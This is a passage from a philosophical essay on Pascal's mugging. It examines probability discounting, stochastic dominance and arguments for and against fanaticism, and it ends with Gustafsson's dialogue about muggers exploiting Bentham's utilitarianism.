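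Pascal would need to estimate his credence very precisely to know which side of the threshold it falls on. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a philosophical defence of long shots raises this as a practical problem for people who reject long shots, because their decisions can depend on extremely small changes in probability. In Russell's second model, Pascal's estimates are typically wrong by a factor of up to 1,000, so he could easily miss a fivefold gap.

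Moving the threshold does not remove the difficulty. Kosonen notes that if utility is unbounded, a chance just above the threshold of a large enough prize can still outweigh any certain good. Giving up a good life for a 1 in 2 quadrillion chance seems no less objectionable than giving it up for a slightly smaller chance. She suggests that a vague threshold might reduce the problem somewhat.

### Choosing a threshold by the length of a life

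A higher threshold would make the mugger's task harder. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* proposes a way to find one, based on the idea that expected utility is a good guide only if an agent takes enough gambles in a lifetime for the results to average out. Under this proposal, the agent ignores an outcome if it would be expected to happen less than once in all the deals of that kind the agent could make in a lifetime. A person who accepted a mugger's deal every second for 60 years would make about 1.9 billion deals. If each had a 10⁻²¹ chance of paying off, that person would almost certainly die without receiving a reward.

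The proposal also implies that people should not wear seat belts, since most people expect less than one serious crash in a lifetime. Its author admits this and considers a lower threshold, such as 0.001 expected occurrences, but has no principled way to choose one. One reader objected that behaviour would change absurdly at the threshold. For a person who lives 80 years, a catastrophe that comes every 80.01 years would not matter, but one that comes every 79.99 years could outweigh everything else.

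The same reader described an "Inverse Lottery" for exploiting people who follow the rule. Ten thousand people take tickets. One of them, chosen at random, has to pay $20,000, and everyone else receives $1. Anyone who ignores a 1 in 10,000 risk sees only the $1 gain. The organiser collects $20,000 and pays out $9,999, for a profit of $10,001.

This scheme needs no magic or astronomical stakes, but it works only if the threshold for ignoring probabilities is high, since the organiser would need more than 2 quadrillion players to exploit Monton's followers in the same way. A discounter who lowers the threshold to avoid the lottery becomes more vulnerable to a mugger with a slightly more convincing story.

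### Dividing a risk into pieces

Hiller and Hasan's mugger complained that anyone can divide a large risk into tiny ones. Another objection to the lifetime rule applies this to an ordinary decision. Suppose an unhealthy diet adds a one-in-a-million risk of each of a million diseases. Each risk alone is small enough to ignore, but if the risks are independent, the chance of getting at least one disease is about 63%.

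Kosonen mentions a possible remedy, which is to treat outcomes with the same utility as a single outcome. A million equally bad diseases then become one outcome that is too likely to ignore. But a swindler can make the outcomes differ slightly in utility. For example, a contract might give the signer a 1% chance of receiving £1 and otherwise make him pay a random sum between £100 and £100,100, to the penny. There are about ten million possible sums, each with a probability of roughly one in ten million. Someone who ignores probabilities below one in a million would disregard all these losses and sign, believing he was certain to gain £1.

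Probability discounting can also violate dominance, the principle that an option is better if it is never worse than another and sometimes better. A free ticket with a one-in-a-trillion chance of a fortune is better than no ticket, but a discounter would value both at zero. He could fix this case by using the outcomes he ignored to break ties. Kosonen says that more complicated cases still cause problems, and it is easy to construct one. Suppose a lottery pays £1,000 with a probability of 99% and £1 otherwise. A second lottery uses the same draw but replaces the £1,000 prize with ten million different larger prizes, and the £1 prize with £2. With a threshold of one in a million, the discounter ignores all the larger prizes and values the second lottery at £2. He values the first at about £990. There is no tie to break, so he chooses the first lottery, even though it always pays less.

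### Ignoring only the extremes

Of the versions Kosonen describes, tail discounting does best on these tests. The agent lists a gamble's possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores a fixed slice of probability at each end. If the slice is one in a million, a man reading the swindler's contract ignores only the few worst sums. He counts nearly all of the 99% chance of losing at least £100, so he refuses. He also prefers the better of the two lotteries. Pascal still keeps his wallet, because the mugger's reward falls entirely within the slice he ignores at the top.

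But a manipulator can make people who follow this rule pay for something they already have. Suppose Pascal ignores the best and worst millionth of every gamble, and holds a raffle ticket with a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning £100,000, which he values at about £100. A manipulator announces that if the ticket wins, he will offer to exchange the prize for a 1 in 10,000 chance of £10 billion.

Pascal knows that he would accept the exchange if he won the raffle, because a 1 in 10,000 chance would then be far above his threshold and he would value the gamble at about £990,000. But before the draw, his chance of winning both the raffle and the £10 billion is only 1 in 10 million, so he considers the exchange worthless. He would therefore pay the manipulator £50 now to withdraw the offer. He ends up with his original ticket and £50 less, although he could have kept the ticket for nothing by refusing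 the exchange.

The manipulator gains £50 without making the exchange. He only has to seem able to offer it, and he can come back whenever Pascal holds another ticket. The scheme works because making a gamble depend on an earlier event lowers the probability of its prizes, which can put that probability below the threshold. Tail discounters therefore violate the independence axiom of expected utility theory, under which a person who prefers X to Y should also prefer a given chance of X to the same chance of Y. Kosonen thinks this may be among the hardest problems for every kind of probability discounting.

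Pascal could escape by resolving in advance to refuse the exchange and then doing so. Tarsney doubts that this helps in general, because it is hard to see why a person's earlier preferences should override the ones he rationally holds when he chooses.

Dropping the numerical threshold and ignoring whatever he knows will not happen would not help Pascal either. Kosonen imagines someone choosing between two lottery tickets. One pays a great prize for guessing all seven numbers, which she knows she has not done. The other pays a modest prize for guessing at least five, which she is less sure about. If she learns that she has five right, she no longer knows that she missed the other two, and she will want to exchange the second ticket for the first. She foresees this, so she too will pay in advance to avoid being offered the exchange.

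Tail discounting ignores only extreme outcomes, so a manipulator can also get around it by offering a small change in the probability of an outcome that is already likely. Balfour's mugger, who wants a pint to help his brewery stop a plague, does this. Suppose Pascal's descendant thinks humanity has an even chance of a future with 10¹⁶ people, and the pint would raise that chance by one in a quadrillion. The change falls in the middle of the range of outcomes, so a tail discounter counts it in full and expects to save ten lives. He would do so even if he ignored the best and worst 1% of every gamble. Tarsney makes the same point about people deciding whether to spend money on reducing the risk of extinction.

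When many people ignore small probabilities, the effects can also add up. Kosonen imagines an asteroid heading for Earth and many defence systems, each with a tiny chance of stopping it. If ten million operators each had an independent one-in-a-million chance and all fired, at least one would almost certainly succeed. But if each operator ignored chances that small, none would fire. The operators could instead consider their joint chance of success, but then what each should do would depend on how many others there were, even if those others were too far away to influence.

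Ignoring tiny probabilities creates a conflict like the one between a utility cap and additive value. In another of Kosonen's cases, someone fires a gun into the air at a crowded celebration. Each person enjoys a moment of excitement and has a negligible chance of being hit, so someone who ignores tiny probabilities would say that the shot is better for everyone, even though the bullet will very probably injure somebody.

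### Stochastic dominance under background uncertainty

The rule based on stochastic dominance in *Exceeding Expectations* compares how likely two options are to reach each level of value. In an example from *Tiny probabilities of great value*, two options each have a 50% chance of saving one life. Otherwise, the first saves three lives and the second saves two. The first dominates because it is at least as likely to save any given number of lives or more, and more likely to save three.

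Almost every decision theorist agrees that choosing a dominated option is irrational. *Exceeding Expectations* proposes that every other choice is permissible, which seems far too lenient. It would permit a person who could save 1,000 lives with a probability of 0.5 to save ten lives with a probability of 0.51 instead, since neither option dominates the other.

Tarsney answers that people who care about the total amount of value in the world never face such choices in isolation, because they are also uncertain how much value there is in lives they cannot affect. This background uncertainty can make one option dominate another.

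Suppose a gamble has an even chance of saving two lives or causing one death, and the alternative is doing nothing. Take any level x of total value. Success lifts the total to x or above whenever the background value is up to two lives below x. Failure drops the total below x whenever the background value is at x or less than one life above it. The first range is twice as wide as the second, so the gamble does more to raise the chance of reaching x than to lower it, as long as the background probability never changes by more than a factor of two over three lives. This holds for every x, so the gamble dominates doing nothing, and the agent has to take it.

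The result depends on several conditions:

1. The value of an option adds to the background value, and the background value is independent of both the choice and its result.
2. The background uncertainty has large tails, meaning that extreme values do not become improbable faster than they would on an exponential curve. A normal distribution fails this test.
3. The background uncertainty is wide compared with what is at stake in the choice.

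The second condition is easier to meet than it looks, because anyone who gives even a small credence to a distribution with large tails ends up with large tails overall. That distribution contributes most of the probability at the extremes.

*Exceeding Expectations* calculates how much difference this makes for an agent who is 95% sure that the background value lies within 500 lives of some central figure. Both gambles below have a 50% chance of causing one death.

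| Possible benefit | Chance needed for positive expected value | Chance needed to dominate doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Saving 2 lives | 0.25 | about 0.2523 |
| Saving 2,000 lives | 0.00025 | about 0.0030 |

The two standards require almost the same chance of winning for the ordinary gamble, but for the long shot, dominance requires a chance about twelve times higher than the other standard does. If the chance lies between the two figures, the agent may gamble or refuse.

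For more extreme long shots, the size of the prize stops mattering. A long shot can dominate a certain gain only if its probability is above roughly the certain gain divided by the spread of the background uncertainty, where the spread is the width of the range containing the middle half of the probability. *Exceeding Expectations* suggests a spread of at least a billion lives for someone who cares about all the value in the universe. Such a person may then save one life for certain rather than take a chance much below one in a billion at a prize of any size.

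Unlike Monton's threshold, this cut-off applies to the whole set of good outcomes, so a swindler gains nothing by dividing a loss into ten million different sums. The cut-off also rises and falls with the price, which a mugger can exploit.

### What the mugger can still ask for

Suppose Pascal cares only about how many happy days he will have, and his uncertainty about that number has a spread of 10,000 days. He may then refuse to give up one day for any chance of gaining more that is below about 1 in 10,000. He thinks the chance that the mugger will deliver is far lower than that, so a larger promise won't change his answer.

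Pascal would have less protection if he cared about everyone. With a spread of a billion lives, at 20,000 days to a life, the cut-off for giving up one happy day is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴. His credence of 10⁻¹⁶ is 500 times too small, so he may still keep his wallet. But if the mugger asks for a five-hundredth of the wallet, a little under five deniers of Pascal's 10 livres, the cut-off falls to 10⁻¹⁶. If the mugger asks for four deniers, the altruistic Pascal has to pay. 600 muggers with unrelated stories could take the whole wallet, four deniers at a time.

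The protection also weakens as uncertainty about the universe grows. *Exceeding Expectations* treats a billion lives as a conservative figure and notes that cosmologists know of no upper limit on how large a finite universe could be. If the spread were 10²⁰ lives, Bostrom's prize of 10¹⁸ happy days would be small by comparison. Dominance would then agree closely with expected value, and the altruistic Pascal would have to hand over his wallet on the original terms. Kosonen warns that stochastic dominance can require people to take extreme long shots.

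A cosmologist with good evidence could bring this about, but the mugger could not do so just by describing a vaster universe, because a tiny credence in his description would hardly change the middle half of the distribution. Tarsney accepts that dominance may require some gambles that look like muggings, and says we would then have learned something about those gambles, not found an objection to the principle. This is reasonable where the conditions hold, since the case for avoiding dominated options is much stronger than most people's intuitions about tiny probabilities. But the mugger's story puts the first condition in doubt. If he is an Operator of the Seventh Dimension, there are presumably other inhabited dimensions, so the background value is not independent of whether he can deliver what he promises.

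## Whether refusing long shots is itself irrational

Every rule that lets Pascal refuse the mugger has other implausible consequences. Some philosophers think this is unavoidable and that accepting long shots is the lesser evil. They defend fanaticism, the view that for any sure good and any positive probability, however small, getting some larger good with that probability is better than getting the sure good. Anyone who maximises expected utility with an unbounded utility function is a fanatic. But the arguments for fanaticism start from weaker assumptions, so they also apply to people who reject expected utility.

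### The devil's tickets

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine someone on her deathbed. God gives her a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that has a 0.999 probability of giving her ten years. She accepts, and he keeps offering swaps, each of which multiplies the prize by 10 and cuts its probability by 0.1%.

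| Swaps | Years of happy life | Probability that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | about 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | about 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | about 2 in 10²² |

Each swap looks like a bargain, but after 50,000 of them she is all but certain to die that night.

Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of the value of gambles has at least one of three unattractive features: recklessness, timidity or non-transitivity. A reckless theory implies fanaticism. Under a timid theory, there is a point at which no increase in the prize can make up for a slight cut in its probability. Under a non-transitive theory, A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

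The proof starts from the premise that a large enough prize can always make up for a slight cut in probability. A finite number of slight cuts will reduce a certainty to any positive probability, and a bigger prize can make each step an improvement. If betterness is transitive, the final long shot is better than the original sure good, as fanatics believe.

A fanatic makes all 50,000 swaps. A woman who caps her utility is timid and stops early. Under the formula from the previous section, with a ceiling worth a million years, she stops after nine swaps, keeping a 99.1% chance of a billion years and turning down a 99.0% chance of ten billion. Ignoring small probabilities is also timid, but it hardly helps her, because with Monton's threshold of 1 in 2 quadrillion she makes about 35,200 swaps before the next one would take her below it.

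Giving up transitivity doesn't stop the devil if he offers the swaps one at a time. The woman can deny that the last ticket is better than the first, but she still thinks each swap is an improvement, so she makes them all. If she thinks the last ticket is worse than the first, the devil can charge her for swapping back to the first and then start again.

A timid theory also has trouble with prizes that are already unlikely. In an example from Beckstead and Thomas, a raffle has a 10% chance of triggering a machine that saves 1,000 lives. A replacement machine saves 10,000 lives, except that 1% of the time it malfunctions and saves only 999. This is surely an improvement. The next model saves 100,000 lives, or 998 if it malfunctions. After 1,000 such upgrades, the machine saves 10¹⁰⁰³ lives when it works and none when it doesn't. The raffle now has a 9.9% chance of saving that many people,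 and by transitivity this is better than the original 10% chance of saving 1,000. Anyone who disagrees has to reject one of the upgrades, even though each saves ten times as many lives when the machine works and only one fewer when it malfunctions.

Fanaticism has consequences that are just as hard to accept. A fanatic would give up any finite good for a tiny chance of a large enough finite reward, and she would also do this for the same chance of an infinite reward, since that is better still. If she pays Bostrom's mugger, she therefore cannot dismiss Pascal's Wager solely on the ground that heaven is infinitely good.

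Many philosophers think that people who are unsure which theory of value is correct should maximise expected utility across the theories they find credible. Beckstead and Thomas argue that, under this approach, anyone who gives fanaticism any credence has to act like a fanatic.

### Ancient Egypt and the Indus Valley

*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) presents a choice between two charities. A donation of $2,000 to the first will certainly prevent one death from malaria. The second studies whether positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future, could be used to run conscious minds. If the universe has the right structure, which it probably doesn't, a donation to this research has a tiny chance of bringing infinitely many blissful lives into existence. A fanatic has to fund the research, even if the chance of success is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.

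Most people find this absurd, but Wilkinson doubts that their intuitions about small probabilities are reliable. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. In another, many people thought an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. These findings are a reason to distrust the intuition, but they don't show that it is wrong about a probability of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, which is far smaller than any in the experiments.

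Wilkinson's case for fanaticism includes a dilemma about scale. Multiplying every prize by the same number seems like it should not change which of two gambles is better, but a cap on utility violates this principle. An agent whose utility is capped at a million utils can prefer a 1 in 1,000 chance of a million happy days, worth 500 utils, to one happy day for certain, worth about 1. If every prize is 10,000 times as large, the same agent prefers the sure prize, because 10,000 sure days are worth about 9,900 utils and the gamble is worth just under 1,000. Critics of fanaticism who keep the principle have to say instead that, for some pair of probabilities as close together as one likes, no prize at the lower probability is better than even a trivial prize at the higher one.

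Someone who thinks the later days of a very long life matter less can accept the first result. That result is harder to accept when the prizes are other people's lives, because the ten-thousandth person saved would have lost as much by dying as the first.

The paper's best-known argument adapts an old objection to the view that a population is better if its average well-being is higher. On that view, whether having a child makes the world better can depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, which seems irrelevant. Wilkinson argues that critics of fanaticism face the same problem, because their judgments about which option is better must also depend on facts about ancient Egypt.

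Suppose a donor would rather save one life for certain than take a one-in-a-million chance of saving any number of lives. She cares about all the value in the world, past and present, and she doesn't know how much there was in ancient Egypt. *Exceeding Expectations* showed that enough background uncertainty can make a long shot stochastically dominate a sure gain. Her uncertainty about Egypt would be enough if it followed a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very thick tails, with half of its probability within a million lives of the centre. If the long shot could save enough lives, she would then have to choose it because she is unsure about Egypt, even though she can't affect what happened there.

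The Indology objection adds the possibility of resolving the uncertainty. Archaeologists know less about the Indus Valley Civilisation (about 3300 to 1300 BCE) than about ancient Egypt. Suppose the donor is uncertain about that civilisation instead, and years of research would tell her exactly how much value it contained. Whatever the answer, it would add the same amount to both of her options, and she would go back to preferring the sure life. She knows this in advance, but she has to prefer the long shot until she does the research.

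She could avoid this by letting the fixed amount affect her ranking, as people with a utility cap do. But then her choice would depend on what happened in the Indus Valley, which is the original objection in a stronger form. The rule based on stochastic dominance has a milder version of the problem, since it requires her to take the long shot before the research but permits her to refuse it afterwards.

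### Russell's coins

In *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) replies that separability, the principle behind the Egyptian argument, is false if stochastic dominance is true and more lives are always better. Separability is the principle that if X is better than Y, then X together with some unaffected part of the world is better than Y together with the same part. Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane first proved the underlying result in 2009, and Zachary Goodsell applied it to populations.

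The proof uses three lotteries whose prizes are happy lives. Lottery W is a St Petersburg game with prizes of 2, 4, 8, and so on. Lotteries X and Y each have the same probabilities as W but prizes one life smaller, at 1, 3, 7, and so on. W stochastically dominates both, so it is better than either.

Russell then arranges the results so that X and Y depend on W and on one extra coin toss. If w is the number of lives that W produces, the results are:

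| Lottery | Extra coin lands heads | Extra coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| W | w | w |
| X | 1 | 2w − 1 |
| Y | 2w − 1 | 1 |
| X and Y together | 2w | 2w |

X and Y have the right probabilities. X, for example, has a 1/2 chance of one life, a 1/4 chance of three and a 1/8 chance of seven. If one lottery is on Earth and another is in a distant galaxy, separability implies that two copies of W are better than X and W together, which are better than X and Y together. But X and Y together always produce 2w lives, as many as two copies of W, so two copies of W would have to be better than themselves.

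Fanatics also have trouble with the principle behind the Indology argument, because they too can foresee changing their minds. Two separate St Petersburg games with the same odds are equally good. But a fanatic who maximises expected value thinks the second game, before it is played, is better than any finite prize, so whatever the first game pays, she will wish she had the second. Beckstead and Thomas show how to construct a similar game for any fanatic, whether or not she maximises expected value.

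A manipulator could use this against her. After she wins eight happy lives, he offers to take them back, along with a small fee, and let her play again. She accepts, and she does the same after every game, so she pays repeatedly and never keeps a prize. He doesn't need to convince her that he can cover every possible prize, because the game has infinite expected value even if there is only a small chance that he can.

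Russell finds neither argument for fanaticism persuasive but doesn't claim to know whether fanaticism is true. The general principles count against it, while restricted versions of them support it.

Wilkinson (2023), in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, defends one such restriction. It applies separability only when the added part of the world is probabilistically independent of the options, so that learning how one turned out would reveal nothing about the other. This blocks Russell's proof, in which the same coins determine all three lotteries. It does not block the Egyptian argument, because what happened in ancient Egypt is independent of whether the donor's long shot succeeds.

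The restriction needs a justification that does not also support the full principle. Wilkinson points out that, however much value ancient Egypt contained, the donor compares the same two options with the same amount added to both. If she would rank them the same way in every case, she should rank them that way while she is still unsure. This reasoning doesn't apply to the two St Petersburg games, because each result of the first game gives the fanatic a different comparison.

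This principle seems reasonable, but it proves less than Wilkinson needs. It rules out the view that the sure life is at least as good as the long shot, since that ranking would still have to hold given her uncertainty about Egypt, and stochastic dominance would then contradict it. It doesn't rule out the view that neither option is better and they aren't equally good, because that view gives no ranking to carry over.

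The restricted form of separability is also stronger than it looks. Wilkinson acknowledges that combining it with stochastic dominance yields almost every verdict of expected value theory, including risk neutrality in ordinary choices. Someone who would rather save ten lives for certain than take an even chance of saving 21 therefore has a reason to doubt the restricted form that is unrelated to tiny probabilities.

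### Requiring neither answer

Fanatics think rationality requires people to prefer a gamble to a sure good, however small its chance of paying off, if the prize is large enough. Anti-fanatics think it requires people to prefer some sure goods to any gamble with a small enough chance of paying off. Someone who rejects fanaticism need not be an anti-fanatic, because rationality might require neither preference. *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (Tarsney 2023) defends the option of ranking neither the gamble nor the sure good above the other.

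Tarsney first notes that real choices rarely pit a certainty against a tiny chance. A voter's candidate usually has a fair chance of winning anyway, and one more vote slightly increases it. If she stays home and watches television, she gets an extra hour of entertainment whoever wins. An anti-fanatic who objects to giving up sure benefits for a tiny chance should object equally to giving them up for a tiny increase in a moderate chance.

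However, this broader anti-fanaticism conflicts with three principles that are hard to reject: that preferences should not run in a circle, that a weak form of dominance holds, and that any outcome could be better or worse than it is.

Suppose a woman is certain to get a million happy years, and she thinks a guaranteed extra day is worth more than a one-in-a-thousand change in her chance of any larger good. A trader offers her the extra day in return for a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing the million years. She accepts, and he makes the offer 999 more times, each time lowering her chance of the million years by another thousandth. She ends up with a certain 1,000 days instead of a certain million years. She approved of every trade, but dominance requires her to prefer what she started with, so her preferences are circular.

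A utility cap and tail discounting both avoid this result, but only because they allow small changes in middling probabilities to outweigh sure gains. Tarsney concludes that neither is anti-fanatical in the wider sense. The same reasoning supports a weak form of fanaticism only with the further assumptions that preferences are transitive and that a rational agent can rank every pair of gambles. Tarsney considers these assumptions much more contentious, and suggests that people who dislike fanaticism should leave some pairs of gambles unranked.

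On this view, Pascal may keep his wallet, but he can't call someone who pays irrational. Leaving gambles unranked, however, gives a manipulator another way to exploit him. If Pascal ranks neither his wallet nor the mugger's promise above the other, removing one livre from the wallet probably won't make him prefer the promise. The mugger could then get him to trade the wallet for the promise, and the promise for the wallet minus a livre. Pascal can protect himself by never accepting anything worse than what he has already given up.

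### Two islands and a rescue boat

Kowalczyk's *Saving Fanaticism* argues for fanaticism about rescues without relying on distant places or the remote past. In its example, a volcano threatens two islands, and a captain has time to reach only one. The captain is certain to reach the small island, where there is one person, but has a one-in-three chance of reaching the large island, where there are four.

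Suppose first that the captain has lost the address book and any of the five is equally likely to be the one on the small island. If the boat heads there, each person has a 1/5 chance of rescue, or 3/15. If it heads for the large island, each person has a 4/5 chance of being there and, if so, a 1/3 chance of rescue, for an overall chance of 4/15. Going to the large island gives each person a higher chance of surviving, so it seems better.

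Finding the address book shouldn't change this. In either case, going to the small island saves one person, and going to the large island saves four if the sea is calm and nobody if it is stormy. If saving one person is as good as saving another, it doesn't matter which names belong to which island.

The same argument works for any numbers. With n people on the small island, m on the large one, and a probability p of reaching the large one, each person's chances in the version without the address book are:

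Small island: n / (n + m)

Large island: p × m / (n + m)

The large island is better whenever p × m is greater than n. If the captain has a one-in-a-trillion chance of reaching it, but two trillion people live there, heading for it roughly doubles everyone's chance of survival compared with saving the one person on the small island.

In this argument, each person gets a better chance of the same good, so nobody gives up a large good for a small chance of a larger one. Kowalczyk therefore thinks it should persuade even people who think individuals may ignore tiny probabilities, provided they still prefer a greater chance of survival to a smaller one. The argument is also compatible with some kinds of risk aversion. A critic could object that the one person on the small island, whom the captain can certainly save, has a special claim to rescue once the captain knows who she is. That objection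 concerns what the captain ought to do, whereas Kowalczyk's conclusion is only about which result is better.

Infinite populations again cause a problem. Imagine an infinite row of people and two possible rescues. Each has a 1/3 chance of saving one person, a 2/9 chance of saving two, a 4/27 chance of saving four, and so on, and the two always save equal numbers. The first rescue starts at the front of the row. The second saves only the second person if it saves one, only the next two if it saves two, only the next four if it saves four, and so on. The first person's chance of survival is 1 under the first rescue and 0 under the second, and everyone else's chance is twice as high under the first. The principle about individual chances implies that the first rescue is better, but the principle that only numbers matter implies that they are equally good.

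The island argument works with finitely many people, so Kowalczyk could restrict the principles to finite cases. But Wilkinson faced the same difficulty with separability, and a principle that fails for infinite groups is somewhat less convincing for finite ones.

### Whether a fanatic has to pay

Even if fanaticism is true, it doesn't imply that Pascal should hand over his wallet. It applies to gambles whose probabilities are already known, and doesn't determine how likely the mugger is to deliver. A fanatic can still refuse if her credence that he will deliver falls at least as fast as the promised reward grows, or if refusing has an equal chance of an equal reward.

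Whether the stakes are personal or moral also matters. Bostrom's Pascal counts only his own happy days, while Wilkinson defends fanaticism about moral value. For choices about one's own life, Wilkinson finds some force in Monton's objection that nobody lives long enough for long shots to average out. The objection is less convincing for moral choices, because how well the world goes depends on many people's decisions, and some of their long shots may succeed. At odds of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, however, even one success would be unlikely without far more decision-makers than Earth will ever have.

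Kowalczyk offers a reason for caution that a fanatic can accept. Suppose a reliable expert says that a small donation has a 1 in 80 quadrillion chance of saving 100 quadrillion lives, which comes to 1.25 expected lives. If the expert's estimate could be wrong by just 1 in 100 quadrillion in either direction, the true figure could be anywhere from 0.25 to 2.25. A fanatic should then be unsure whether the donation is better than saving one life for certain. This argument supports caution about a fixed offer, but a mugger can raise his promise until even the lowest probability estimate favours paying, unless that estimate is zero.

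In *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, Kaczmarek argues that fanatics can refuse muggers without refusing long shots in general. In a case called Mugger, a shifty man asks for some pocket change and promises to cast a spell that will save a quadrillion people in another dimension. In Moonshot, a warlord is withholding medicine that would save millions of children. For the same pocket change, she promises to release it if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in seven days. Kaczmarek stipulates that the two offers have the same expected value, but would accept the warlord's and refuse the mugger's.

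On this account, the two cases differ because snow in Los Angeles is unlikely but fits our understanding of the world, whereas the spell would force us to abandon it. Kaczmarek calls an outcome outlandish if it can happen only under models of the world that together receive a tiny share of the agent's credence. A rational agent may ignore such outcomes however large the reward. But she must not ignore an event just because it conflicts with one of two physical theories that she finds equally plausible. For example, she shouldn't switch on a device in her garage if one of the theories implies that it would destroy the world.

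This rule fits ordinary judgement better than a simple probability threshold does, and it lets the agent change her mind. If the sky opened, she would give more credence to models that include magic, and the mugger's offer would no longer be outlandish. But the rule still needs a level of credence below which she may ignore a model, and a mugger can try to make his story just credible enough to exceed it. The rule may also excuse her from funding the positronium research, which depends on the universe having a structure it probably lacks. If she ignores that research, she is no longer a fanatic in Wilkinson's sense.

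Kaczmarek also notes that permission to ignore outlandish outcomes is too loose. Suppose two outlandish bets are equally likely to pay, but one pays twice as much. An agent could ignore the larger prize, count the smaller one, and choose the worse bet. Requiring her to ignore both prizes would solve this, but it would not protect her from ordinary lies, since the warlord might destroy the medicine whether or not it snows.

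Balfour's mugger says a pint of beer will fund a vaccine and prevent human extinction, a story that needs no magic. Kaczmarek replies that someone with a mundane story will eventually have to add fantastic claims, because, as we understand the world, there is a limit to how much one person can do. But this mugger never raises his promise, because the 10¹⁶ future lives he starts with are enough to get him the beer.

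The mugger warns Pascal that the future of humanity will mug him every waking moment for the rest of his life, since even choosing between two grocery shops could affect it. The road to one shop passes an important diplomatic building, so Pascal might crash into an envoy who is about to secure a treaty that would make nuclear war less likely. But Pascal can also invent a reason to choose that shop. It has calming blue packaging, while its rival has aggressive orange packaging. Buying there helps it stay open, so a future leader who shops there might be less likely to make a rash decision.

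Pascal suggests treating the risks as equal and choosing whichever shop suits him. The mugger answers that having a story for each shop doesn't make the stories equally likely, and that even the smallest difference is enough to settle the choice. If one route makes extinction less likely by just 1 in 10¹⁸, it saves an expected hundredth of a life, or 200 days. Dividing this by 100, because humanity will probably die out early anyway, still leaves two days, far more than the few minutes Pascal might save by taking the other road. Neither disbelief in magic nor Kaczmarek's rule helps Pascal, because car crashes and bad moods are part of any sensible model of the world.

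Wilkinson, who would accept Pascal's Wager in moral cases, suggests that Pascal's mugging may still be avoidable because it requires someone acting strategically to get what he wants. An expected value maximiser might avoid it by using a richer decision rule for dealing with such agents, though Wilkinson calls this speculation and has no concrete proposal. Such a rule could cover the stranger in the alley, and perhaps the man in the pub, since both tell their stories to get paid. It would not help Pascal choose between the shops, because the envoy on the road wants nothing from him.

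## Exploiting a declared moral theory: Bentham's mugging

In Gustafsson's dialogue, Bentham looks for the kind of rule Wilkinson has in mind, but for use against a simpler mugger. This mugger makes no improbable claims and can bargain only with his own fingers. Bentham revises his moral theory four times. The mugger defeats the first three revisions, and the fourth works only because Bentham declines to explain it.

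### Ten pounds or a finger

Bentham starts as an act utilitarian, judging each act by the utility it produces. When the mugger just asks for ten pounds, Bentham refuses because he would put the money to better use himself. The mugger then threatens to harm his own finger unless Bentham pays. The mugger has a pin showing that he is a deontologist, someone who thinks that certain acts are right or wrong whatever their consequences, so he keeps his word, which makes the threat credible.

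The mugger unfolds a poster showing the choice in two stages. Bentham moves first. If he pays, the matter ends there. If he keeps the money, the mugger decides whether to cut off his own finger, and a thick line shows that he would. The Swedish translation, *Benthams blåsning* (Gustafsson 2026), labels the outcomes with sums of money and a lost finger, but not with utilities, so the figures here are invented. Suppose £10 does 10 units of good if Bentham keeps it and 2 if the mugger gets it, and losing a finger does 1,000 units of harm.

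| Bentham | Mugger | Total utility |
|---|---|---|
| Pays | Has no reason to cut | 2 |
| Keeps the money | Cuts off his finger | −990 |
| Keeps the money | Keeps his finger | 10 |

The last outcome is the best, but Bentham can't bring it about alone. The mugger would cut off his own finger if Bentham refused, so Bentham is choosing between 2 and −990, and he has to pay. He protests that the mugger should just keep the finger. The mugger replies that an act utilitarian should care about what the mugger would do, not what the mugger should do.

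Paying sacrifices 8 units and refusing risks 1,000, so Bentham should pay if he thinks there is more than a 0.8% chance that the mugger will carry out his threat. That is far above Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000, so ignoring tiny probabilities would not protect him. The mugger also keeps his finger when Bentham pays, so he can make the same threat again.

Some philosophers would say that Bentham does the right thing. In *What we owe to hypocrites*, Frick (2016) describes a man named Jones who comes to the door with a pistol and credibly threatens to kill himself unless he gets $20. Frick thinks that even people who reject utilitarianism should agree that refusing is wrong, because $20 is trivial compared with a life. This view is harder to accept as the price rises. If each further £10 also means a loss of 8 units, Bentham would have to pay anything up to £1,250 to save a single finger.

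### What the mugger could do and what he would do

When the two meet again, Bentham has become a rule utilitarian. He now believes he should play his part in whatever combination of everyone's acts would produce the most utility. In the best combination, he keeps his money and the mugger keeps his finger, so he no longer has to pay.

The mugger suggests a collaboration instead. For ten pounds he could take a course called *Effective Benevolence* and become an effective altruist, someone who, like Bentham, tries to do as much good as possible. If that would be worth 500 units, the best combination is for Bentham to pay and the mugger to take the course. But another thick line, on a second poster, shows that the mugger would pocket the money. He says this shouldn't matter to a rule utilitarian, because he could take the course.

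An act utilitarian would have refused, since paying would actually produce 2 units and keeping the money would produce 10. Under his new theory, Bentham ignores what the mugger would do, which protects him from the finger scheme but leaves him open to an ordinary swindle.

This weakness also matters outside the dialogue. Sunstein (2025), in *Is Resistance Futile?*, argues that act utilitarians often give in to extortion, and discusses the law firms and universities that the Trump administration pressured in 2025. Each might judge it safest to give in, even if all would do better by resisting together. Rule utilitarians might resist, but Sunstein (2026), in *Act Utilitarianism, Rule Utilitarianism, Rebellion, Resistance*, warns that their resistance may accomplish nothing. A firm that resists alone resembles Bentham paying for the course, because it is doing its part in a plan that nobody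 else is following.

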